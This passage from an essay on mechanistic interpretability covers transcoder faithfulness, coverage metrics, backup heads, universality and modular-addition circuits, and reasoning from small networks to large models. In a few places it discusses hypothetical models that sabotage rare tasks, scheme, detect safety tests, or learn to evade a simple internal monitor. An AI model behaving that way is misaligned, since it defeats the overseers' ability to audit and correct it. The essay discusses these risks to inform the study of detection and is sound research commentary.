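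*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) raises a further doubt. It tests the method on a toy model that computes logical functions through known steps. The transcoder gave the right output but misrepresented how the model computed it, replacing a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of one-step circuits. The usual training penalty, which rewards the transcoder for using few features, can encourage this. There is preliminary evidence of a similar problem in real language models, where transcoders of two different designs sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

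In the toy model, the transcoder removed steps rather than adding false ones. If it errs the same way in Haiku, the Texas step is probably real, especially since the swap worked in the original model. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a transcoder that merged two steps into one would produce that connection.

### What the percentages measure

The coverage figures from these studies look comparable, but each is a share of something different.

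| Fragment | Coverage | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit, GPT-2 small | 87% | The score gap between two names, with the MLP layers intact |
| 45 components, Chinchilla | 80% | All direct contributions towards the right letter, ignoring those against it |
| Three dimensions of the correct letter heads, Chinchilla | 65–80% | The variance in the heads' queries and keys |
| Attribution graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | The prompts tried, by the researchers' own judgement |

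There is no way to convert one of these figures into another. The three dimensions in Chinchilla miss 20–35% of the variance, yet the heads worked just as well on ordinary questions without that variance. In another case, a direction with very little variance might carry the one signal that matters. The figure for Haiku is the share of prompts on which researchers learned something interesting, however much they left unexplained, so it does not mean that anyone understands a quarter of the model.

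A worse explanation may even score better. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads, including the negative heads. Its score gap came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the more complete circuit's differed by 0.46. The simpler circuit probably benefited from errors that cancelled out, since it lacked both heads that lower the gap and heads that raise it.

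The result also depends on what researchers substitute for the components they remove. Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages over sentences with the same grammar. Those averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the 87% measures how well the circuit selects between names, not how the model determines that a name is needed. Averages over ordinary text would remove more information and make the test harder. Leo Gao (2025) writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone has devised. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics so that they can detect any progress.

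### Claims of presence and claims of absence

A partial explanation of a network can support the claim that a certain computation occurs. Swapping Texas for California changed Haiku's answer in the way the explanation predicted, which is good evidence for the intermediate step regardless of what the rest of the model was doing. Showing that nothing else matters is much harder, because that claim covers every other component, every combination of components and every input on which the model might behave differently.

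The indirect-object circuit shows how easily an absence claim can go wrong. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they disabled all the name mover heads at once, but the score gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". Several had behaved quite differently before the ablation. Someone who had found the name movers and tried to remove the behaviour by disabling them would have seen it continue.

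Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They had not tested this explanation. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of their results on Chinchilla too.

The MLP layers in GPT-2 small posed a similar problem. The model still did well when the researchers disabled any one of these layers except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they disabled all the later ones together. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss that they are essential as a group.

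After finding the backups, Wang and colleagues devised a stricter test, which they called completeness. Let C be the circuit, M the whole model, K any set of heads in the circuit, and F the average score gap. If the circuit contains everything relevant, then removing K should leave the circuit and the model with nearly the same performance, so

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A search designed to find bad cases then found sets for which the difference was as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score gap. The circuit that explained 87% of the behaviour under one test could therefore be wrong by as much under another.

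Researchers can more easily show that one part of a network does not influence another when the network is very small, because they can check the weights directly, as they could for ARC's running-maximum circuit. In a transformer, the residual stream connects every component to all later ones, so researchers can seldom rule out an influence by finding no connection.

If an explanation accounts for 95% of a model's performance, the missing 5% might be harmless noise spread over all inputs, or it might include a mechanism that determines what the model does in one rare, dangerous situation. The 95% figure is an average, so it could be the same in either case. For example, if a model sabotages one task in 10,000, an explanation that ignores sabotage still correctly predicts the model's behavior on 99.99% of tasks.

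Lindsey and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about safety audits. They think their method may sometimes catch a problem, but they see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters. If it found nothing wrong, they would lower their estimate of the danger only a little. Partial understanding is therefore much more useful for detecting a danger than for ruling one out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a search would find such a mechanism one time in four. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still about 7.7%. A search that caught 99 out of 100 such mechanisms would bring it down to about 0.1%.

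### Is partial understanding enough?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects the whole approach. Glitchwire's *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI* summarises his argument that advanced AI systems resemble brains and ecosystems, in that their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts, depends on context and has no single cause. Nobody can predict the weather by following every air molecule, and looking for a complete chain of reasoning inside a model may be just as futile. The work on Haiku lends this some support, because its most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. Apparently, only an enormous causal graph could describe that complexity faithfully.

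Forecasters predict the weather, though, using coarser quantities such as pressure and temperature. The Texas features in Haiku are coarse in the same way, and changing them had the expected effect. Hendrycks's analogy is a stronger argument against complete explanations of a model than against partial ones. Nobody yet knows how much of a model's behaviour such coarse descriptions can explain.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts answers sceptics with practical results. According to Potts, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and other findings improved steering and image-recognition models. If so, this research is not futile, but these gains all came from partial knowledge and do not show that anyone can explain a whole model. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave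 as interpretability. Hendrycks could welcome that work and still think that circuits are a dead end.

People who study the insides of models disagree mainly over how much understanding to aim for. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, wants to understand networks fully, for two main reasons. The first is that full understanding would help with debugging. A programmer who prints out a few values at a time gets scattered clues that can mislead, whereas a debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects deep understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model might be scheming. The second reason is that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

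By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, partly because it found progress disappointing. It now chooses problems that bear directly on safety and tries the simplest methods first. The team argues that the field's useful results came from highly incomplete understanding. In its view, networks contain some clear structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have had success with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, said that ambitious reverse engineering was useless when Anthropic needed to stop a model from recognising safety tests, and that using the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts worked.

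That example shows that a very partial method can solve an urgent problem, but not that such methods will be enough for a model that hides its reasoning. A commenter on Gao's post made the related point that if developers train a model against a simple internal signal, the model may learn to behave badly without triggering it. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would give developers more ways to correct the cause. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different concern, that a tool describing a model's activations in words might report that the model was "reasoning about being evaluated" when the activations contain no such thing. The tool could still be useful even if its explanations were false.

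Another commenter doubted that Gao's goal is possible, arguing that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could keep in mind. Looking up only the part relevant to a particular question would not help much, the commenter argued, because a fully reliable answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter had become less hopeful about strong but imperfect arguments because of self-repair and negative heads, both of which appear in the indirect-object circuit. The commenter still wanted the ambitious research to continue, since its results seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

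Gao responds to worries about scale by starting with small models. OpenAI's team has trained new language models in which most connections are zero, and it can explain behaviours about as complex as the indirect-object task with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The indirect-object circuit uses more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team built models that are easy to interpret instead of explaining existing ones. Gao also acknowledges that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. The team hopes to produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

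The DeepMind team trusts that route less. It thinks researchers who study toy models, or even GPT-2 small, can too easily spend their time on quirks that do not occur in the most advanced models. It still thinks such projects can be great, but it wants researchers to make a stronger case for why their results should matter elsewhere.

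## When two networks use the same mechanism

One way to make that case is to show that other networks learn the same mechanism. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that they often do. Their universality hypothesis is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four image-recognition networks of different designs. The same networks also had neurons that respond to a blurry area next to a finely patterned one, which helps locate the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

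Such resemblances can mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs. Their activations would correlate across two networks even though the features differ. Olah and colleagues thought a convincing demonstration would involve matching features over several layers and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network, but they had not done this. In their view, if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for them in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

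*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same underlying principles, but each network implements them with a somewhat arbitrary selection of features and circuits. If only the weak form is true, a researcher can learn from a small network which family of mechanisms to look for in a large model, but not which member of that family the large model uses.

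### Five kinds of correspondence

It is not obvious what "the same circuit" means. The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one network has no reason to do the same job as the third head in another, even if both have the same architecture and training data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms might correspond:

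- **Functional:** the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they occupy the same layer, or a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, for example, works together with a head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configurational:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations, or have a similar geometric shape there.

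Trott considers only the functional kind strictly necessary, but thinks the others can strengthen the case that two circuits really are alike.

Trott tested timing and position on Pythia, a family of English language models that suits such comparisons because its developers released many versions trained on the same data. The study used four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds of each, meaning nine training runs from different random starting points. It looked for heads that attend to the previous token. Trott ran each model on ten short stories at 16 stages of its training, and scored each head on each sentence by

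R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i−1)

This is the average share of attention that the sentence's n tokens, from the second onwards, give to the token before them.

Heads with high scores appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, when the models had processed roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the top head's score across all the models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest models, the strongest heads tended to be in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and their relative depth was only loosely similar across model sizes.

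The study measured where the heads attend, not what the rest of the model does with the information, so it did not test functional correspondence. The models also shared their training data and most of their design. Another company's model, trained on different text, might follow a different timetable.

In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed whole circuits for several simple tasks, including the indirect-object task, through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits emerged after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes. Even when different heads took over parts of a circuit later in training, the overall algorithm tended to stay the same. This is better evidence for transfer, because it concerns what the components do and includes models above a billion parameters. It also suggests that researchers should look for a head in a large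 model by its behaviour rather than its position.

*What, Where, and How* (2026), which studies models of computer code, criticises earlier research for mostly treating universality as a yes-or-no question. The ranking of languages by how much circuitry they share was consistent across its models, but the amount shared was not. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that even one model can use different mechanisms for what looks like one task. The researchers wrote several variants of each task and searched for a circuit for each. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. If a model has two mechanisms for a task, there is no single answer to whether another model does the task "the same way". The researchers found no such pairs among their arithmetic variants, which makes addition a comparatively fair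 test of universality.

### Addition on a clock

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs, and started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through them. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

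By then the network had arranged the numbers on circles. It represented a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Adding two numbers then amounts to a rotation. On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees, and the calculation for 7 + 8 goes as follows.

1. The number 7 becomes the point at 210 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5. The number 8 becomes the point at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87.
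2. Two school identities give the coordinates of the combined angle. The cosine is cos 7w · cos 8w − sin 7w · sin 8w, which is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. The sine is sin 7w · cos 8w + cos 7w · sin 8w, which is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Those are the coordinates of the point at 90 degrees: the rotation went to 450 degrees, a full turn and a quarter.
3. Each possible answer c receives the score cos(30° × (15 − c)). The right answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

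With 113 numbers, a single circle would leave the right answer almost tied with another candidate, which would score 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, each of which spaces the numbers differently, and added up the results:

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ · cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113 and k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

Here αₖ is the strength of wave k. All five waves peak at the right answer and tend to cancel out elsewhere. If they were equally strong, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

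This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's real scores. Removing any of the five frequencies seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70%, so those other frequencies were apparently noise. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed simple formulas with a single frequency, and the network stayed just as accurate when Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with the formulas. They found broadly similar results in networks with other depths and other prime numbers.

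They also used the explanation to study how the network trained. The circuit formed between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its performance on those pairs improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Two networks with the same test score could therefore be at quite different stages of learning the same mechanism.

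### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and found that a very similar network used a different one. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers on circles. The ordinary network used the clock. The one with fixed attention averaged the two points and worked from their midpoint, which lies inside the circle, as toppings do on a pizza.

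On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 fall on this one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. For a single circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

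The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, it is zero for 1 and 7 because their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a single circle cannot distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause a similar problem. The network compensated for this by using several circles that fail on different pairs. Its accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% with three. The clock network got every answer right with three circles.

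Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the pizza network and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed a reasonable partial explanation, and a researcher who expected a clock could easily have reported finding one.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply to the clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Some networks seemed to combine both algorithms, and many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers on clear circles, compared with 10% of those with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. The cut-off for a clear circle was strict, and they left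 the other algorithms for later study. Even so, the best-known explanation of modular addition seems to cover only a minority of the networks they trained, and an even smaller share of the deeper ones, which have more in common with language models.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the variety is mostly superficial, because clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer perceptrons all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each neuron in these networks similarly responds to a regularly spaced set of candidates that includes the right answer. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different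 sets, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and perceptrons, with both prime and composite moduli.

Both papers can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of abstraction. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with a list or a queue. The more abstract description holds for more networks, but it leaves out details that someone monitoring a network might need. For example, the Chinese remainder account covers clocks as well as pizzas, but unlike the pizza formula, it doesn't predict which pairs of numbers the network will answer with the least confidence.

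*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, also learns modular addition with periodic features and trigonometric identities, even though its inputs and outputs are images. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies modular multiplication. Earlier analyses had found that networks use nearly all frequencies for this task, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. The paper replaces the usual Fourier transform with one suited to multiplication and finds a few clear frequencies.

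The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. In this list 2 is second and 6 is third, so their product is the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network adds these places as if on a clock, wrapping around at the end of the list. Its mechanism had looked unfamiliar only because researchers had used the wrong coordinates. The same could happen in a large model, so a failed search for a known mechanism is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

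### Three explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to find the single reordering that has the same effect as two performed in succession. They proposed that the networks use a general form of the clock. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small grid of numbers, and combining two rotations amounts to multiplying their matrices. Every finite group has a limited number of basic matrix forms, called irreducible representations. In their account, the network uses these forms to convert each reordering to a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and checks which candidate reordering matches the product.

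The same account seemed to fit seven groups and two architectures, which looked like good evidence for weak universality. However, in 50 training runs on reorderings of five objects, the networks did not always learn the same representations, or even the same number of them. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but the results did not follow that rule.

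Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up but concluded instead that the neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets. For example, a neuron's two inputs might cancel out exactly when the combined reordering puts object 5 in first place. Twenty-five such facts, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any reordering. They found no sign that the networks store or multiply matrices, apart from the simplest representation, which records only whether a reordering is odd or even. In one intervention to test this, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should make the cancellation easier to detect if the coset account is right. The loss fell sharply, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

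Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked. The matrices in these networks shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. In a common case, the set is five vectors evenly spaced in four dimensions. Neurons built from such a set have both the properties that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and those that Stander and colleagues noticed, so each team had correctly described part of the network.

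The new account also explains some of the apparently arbitrary choices. Two of the representations have four dimensions each, but the networks learn one far more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors for the more common one has 5 members and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair, while the smallest set for the other has 10 and needs 100 neurons.

Like Gross and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by how much accuracy it could be used to prove. They trained 100 networks on reorderings of five objects. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers found that many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. They claim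 to understand only about half of the networks, though all of them have the same architecture and do the same task perfectly or nearly so.

The interventions had not exposed these gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results still appeared to support it. They concluded that a failed intervention is strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one is weaker evidence in its favour. This matters for language models because successful interventions are often the best evidence available. The teams studying reorderings also had advantages that nobody has with a language model, since they could test every possible input and already knew the mathematics of the task.

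### Addition in language models

Language models normally do ordinary addition, in which 7 + 8 is 15, so circles alone are not enough. However, addition modulo 10 gives the last digit of the sum. A model could combine that digit with the approximate size of the answer to get the exact answer.

In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found both ingredients in a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters that had been further trained on addition. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the MLP layers approximate the size of the answer with low-frequency waves, and the attention layers use high-frequency waves for the modular part. Models that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition from scratch used only the low frequencies and were less accurate, so the useful circles apparently came from earlier training on ordinary text.

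In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a related structure in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models represent a number on a helix, which combines circles with a straight axis for the number's size. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add a and b, a model manipulates their helices to produce the helix for a + b. Interventions showed that the helix affects the answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add with a version of the clock. This is the most direct match so far between the small transformer and large language models.

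Two other studies describe addition differently. Lindsey and colleagues applied their attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum, while the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for instance, only 95 fits. The exact path looks more like a memorised table of digit pairs than a rotation. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They traced most of the models' accuracy to neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers consistent with it.

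These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that promotes every answer ending in 5 could count as a heuristic, an entry in a table or part of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Attribution graphs might make a smooth wave look like a table, since they are built from separate, rarely active features. But the researchers used different methods, mostly on different models, so it is hard to tell whether the models differ or only the descriptions do. The same problem arose in the much smaller networks that combine reorderings, and the proofs that exposed the gaps there have worked only on very small networks.

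Periodic features are the part of the small-network account that carried over most clearly. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds them in the number representations of all kinds of language models. It also shows why their presence doesn't establish that a model adds by rotation. Whether a simple linear classifier could use the features depends on the training data, the architecture, the optimizer and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In models that learn only addition, the tokenizer determines whether periodic features appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which one a model learns depends partly on the optimizer. The evidence that periodic features matter in practice is somewhat better. *Close enough?* describes work in which researchers could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer follows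 a sine wave.

A more general principle may also have carried over. Haiku narrows down the answer by combining two partial constraints, much as the small networks do in McCracken and colleagues' account. But the resemblance is loose, and researchers could not have learned from it which constraints to look for.

The details mostly did not transfer. The small transformer's five frequencies have no special meaning, and another training run could easily produce different ones, whereas the circles in language models follow decimal notation. Language models also seem to have machinery for estimating the size of an answer and for carrying digits. The small networks have neither, because their answers wrap around and they have no digits to carry. *Close enough?* cites evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in language models that read a number such as 347 as one token. It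 also cites an explanation for why wrong answers to very long sums are often off by one: noise can push an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits.

No one has explained addition in a language model as completely as in the small transformer, where five frequencies accounted for almost everything and the researchers could delete the rest. Language models may not use the small networks' clock even when a question is naturally modular. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Meta's Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. To find the month eight months after July, a network like Nanda and colleagues' would rotate around a circle of twelve to reach March. Llama apparently computes 7 + 8 = 15 instead, so a researcher who searched it only for the twelve-month rotation could miss how it finds the answer.

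## The inference from small networks to large ones

The example of the months shows how an inference from a small network can go wrong. Written out in full, the reasoning that would lead a researcher to predict rotation in Llama has five premises:

1. Researchers have explained the small network correctly.
2. The large model shares the causes that produced the mechanism in the small network.
3. The fragment that researchers find in the large model is the same mechanism.
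4. What remains unexplained in the large model does not overturn the conclusion.
5. The conclusion is precise enough to act on.

If all five premises hold, developers can use what they learned from the small network to monitor the large model or to decide how to build the next one. The prediction about months fails because the second premise does not hold. The small transformer learned only arithmetic on a circle, whereas Llama had presumably learned ordinary addition from text and could reuse it.

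If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. A researcher who uses a small network only for ideas about what to look for in a large one does not need most of these premises to be true, because even a poor explanation of the small network may suggest a mechanism that exists in the large one.

### The premises one by one

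The best support for the first premise is that researchers can test a small network on every input and sometimes prove a lower bound on its accuracy. But the coset explanation and the short list of fully understood AlgZoo networks show that the premise is less certain than it looks. The premise is easier to satisfy if the explanation has to be correct only for the part that transfers.

The best support for the second premise is that small and large transformers have similar parts and are trained in similar ways, often on the same task of predicting text. Trott suggests looking for mechanisms closely tied to tokens and to that task. Attending to the previous token should help almost any language model, so heads that do it are good candidates for transfer. In the Pythia models, the growth curves of these heads had an average correlation of 0.99 between training runs of the same size and 0.95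 between different sizes. Pairs of larger models matched more closely than pairs of smaller ones. If that pattern is general, a medium-sized model is a better guide to a large one than a tiny network.

However, two systems can share a mechanism in outline and still differ in important ways. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes three levels of difference between populations in social science: how common the relevant conditions are, how strongly each cause acts, and which causes are connected at all. For example, extra teaching might improve test results in one school but worsen them in another where classmates look down on pupils who need it. Adjusting for the amount of extra teaching would not help, because its effect has the opposite sign in the second school. Similarly, two models may contain the same attention head but use it on different inputs, give its output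 different weight, or connect it to different later components.

Researchers can test the third premise by checking whether the components do the same job and whether the same interventions have the same effects. They also need to compare the expected mechanism with at least one plausible rival, as the clock and pizza algorithms showed.

The fourth premise gets some support from experiments on the large model itself, such as the swap of Texas for California in Haiku, which worked while the unexplained parts were still running. But a monitor also has to work on prompts nobody has tried, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that an intervention can change what the unexplained parts of a network do.

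How precise a conclusion has to be depends on the decision. In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) distinguishes between asking whether a policy that worked in one place will have any effect elsewhere, whether the effect will be similar, and exactly how large it will be. The third question usually requires the strongest assumptions. A developer who wants to pick outputs for human review may only need to know that a probe fires more often on bad ones. To block outputs automatically, the developer also needs to know the rate of false alarms on real traffic, and would have to measure it on the large model because a small network trained on different data cannot provide it.

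### Similarities, differences and open questions

Philosophers have studied arguments of this kind for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth: they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, represented such arguments as a table with one column for each system. Known similarities form the positive analogy, known differences the negative analogy, and properties of the first system that may or may not occur in the second the neutral analogy. The terms go back to John Maynard Keynes. For addition, the table might look like this:

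| | Small transformer | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Transformer; represents numbers with periodic features | Transformer; represents numbers with periodic features |
| Negative analogy | One layer; answers wrap around | Dozens of layers; answers can keep growing, so digits have to carry |
| Neutral analogy | Adds by rotation | Disputed |

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes an analogy's conclusion a little more probable. Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which hold between the two things being compared, from vertical relations, which hold between the properties of each one, such as any connection between having a moon and supporting life. The vertical relations matter more here because periodic features lead to addition by rotation only if later parts of the model combine them in the right way. A model could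 instead use the same features to look up memorised answers.

An analogy can also be useful without making its conclusion probable. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might relieve pain like morphine, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. The analogy gave him a reason to run those tests, but the tests provided the evidence. Researchers can experiment on large networks too, so they can use findings from small ones to choose what to test.

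### The extrapolator's circle

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews *Across the Boundaries*, a 2008 book in which the philosopher Daniel Steel asks when a causal finding in one population justifies a conclusion about another. The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easiest to justify for researchers who know the least, because they know of no relevant differences.

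Checking that two populations share the relevant mechanism before extrapolating from one to the other requires knowing the mechanism in the target population, and a researcher who knows that no longer needs the other population. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. For example, a researcher can be sure that a small transformer is a good model of how Llama adds only after finding out how Llama adds.

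Khosrowi's 2021 paper treats the circle as a matter of degree and renames it the extrapolator's bind. Once all the evidence from the target is in, the original finding should still make a reasonable difference to the conclusion or to one's confidence in it. By this measure, small networks have contributed little to many successes in interpreting language models. For example, researchers found the attention heads that pick the right letter in Chinchilla by experimenting on Chinchilla itself.

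Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, which compares the two systems only at the stages where an important difference is likely. The main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could not ethically give people the poison, so they compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise it. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, only mice neutralised the poison very effectively. Experiments on human cells also showed DNA damage like that in rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in a living person.

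It is best to compare the systems at a bottleneck, a late stage that every effect of the cause has to pass through. Khosrowi describes the aflatoxin case as a chain,

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y,

where C is exposure, Y is cancer and E is the bottleneck. If changes in C reach E in both species, any differences at the earlier stages were not enough to block the effect. Researchers can then conclude that C matters to Y in both. Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts whether even this example escapes the circle.

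The final residual stream is a bottleneck in a transformer, since everything that affects the next token has to pass through it. But it is so close to the output that comparing two networks there would reveal little more than comparing their answers. Earlier stages are more informative, but backup components may bypass them. For addition, the representation of the sum would be a reasonable compromise. If it is periodic in both networks, and altering it alters the answer in both, then periodic features matter in both. That would not prove that the large model produced them by rotation, because comparative process tracing shows that a cause matters rather than exactly how it works.

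The method also works better for explaining something that has already happened, which Khosrowi calls attributive extrapolation, than for predictive extrapolation, in which neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do the same in a region where nobody has had them. Existing data from the second region cannot show whether people would hang the nets up or use them for fishing. Researchers can still test the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with the nets.

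Explaining how Haiku names a state capital is attributive, while forecasting whether a model will sabotage a task it has never encountered is predictive. AI researchers have an advantage over the government in the example, because they can copy the model and test the copy in a staged version of the situation. But this may not settle the question, because a model that detects the test may behave differently in real use.

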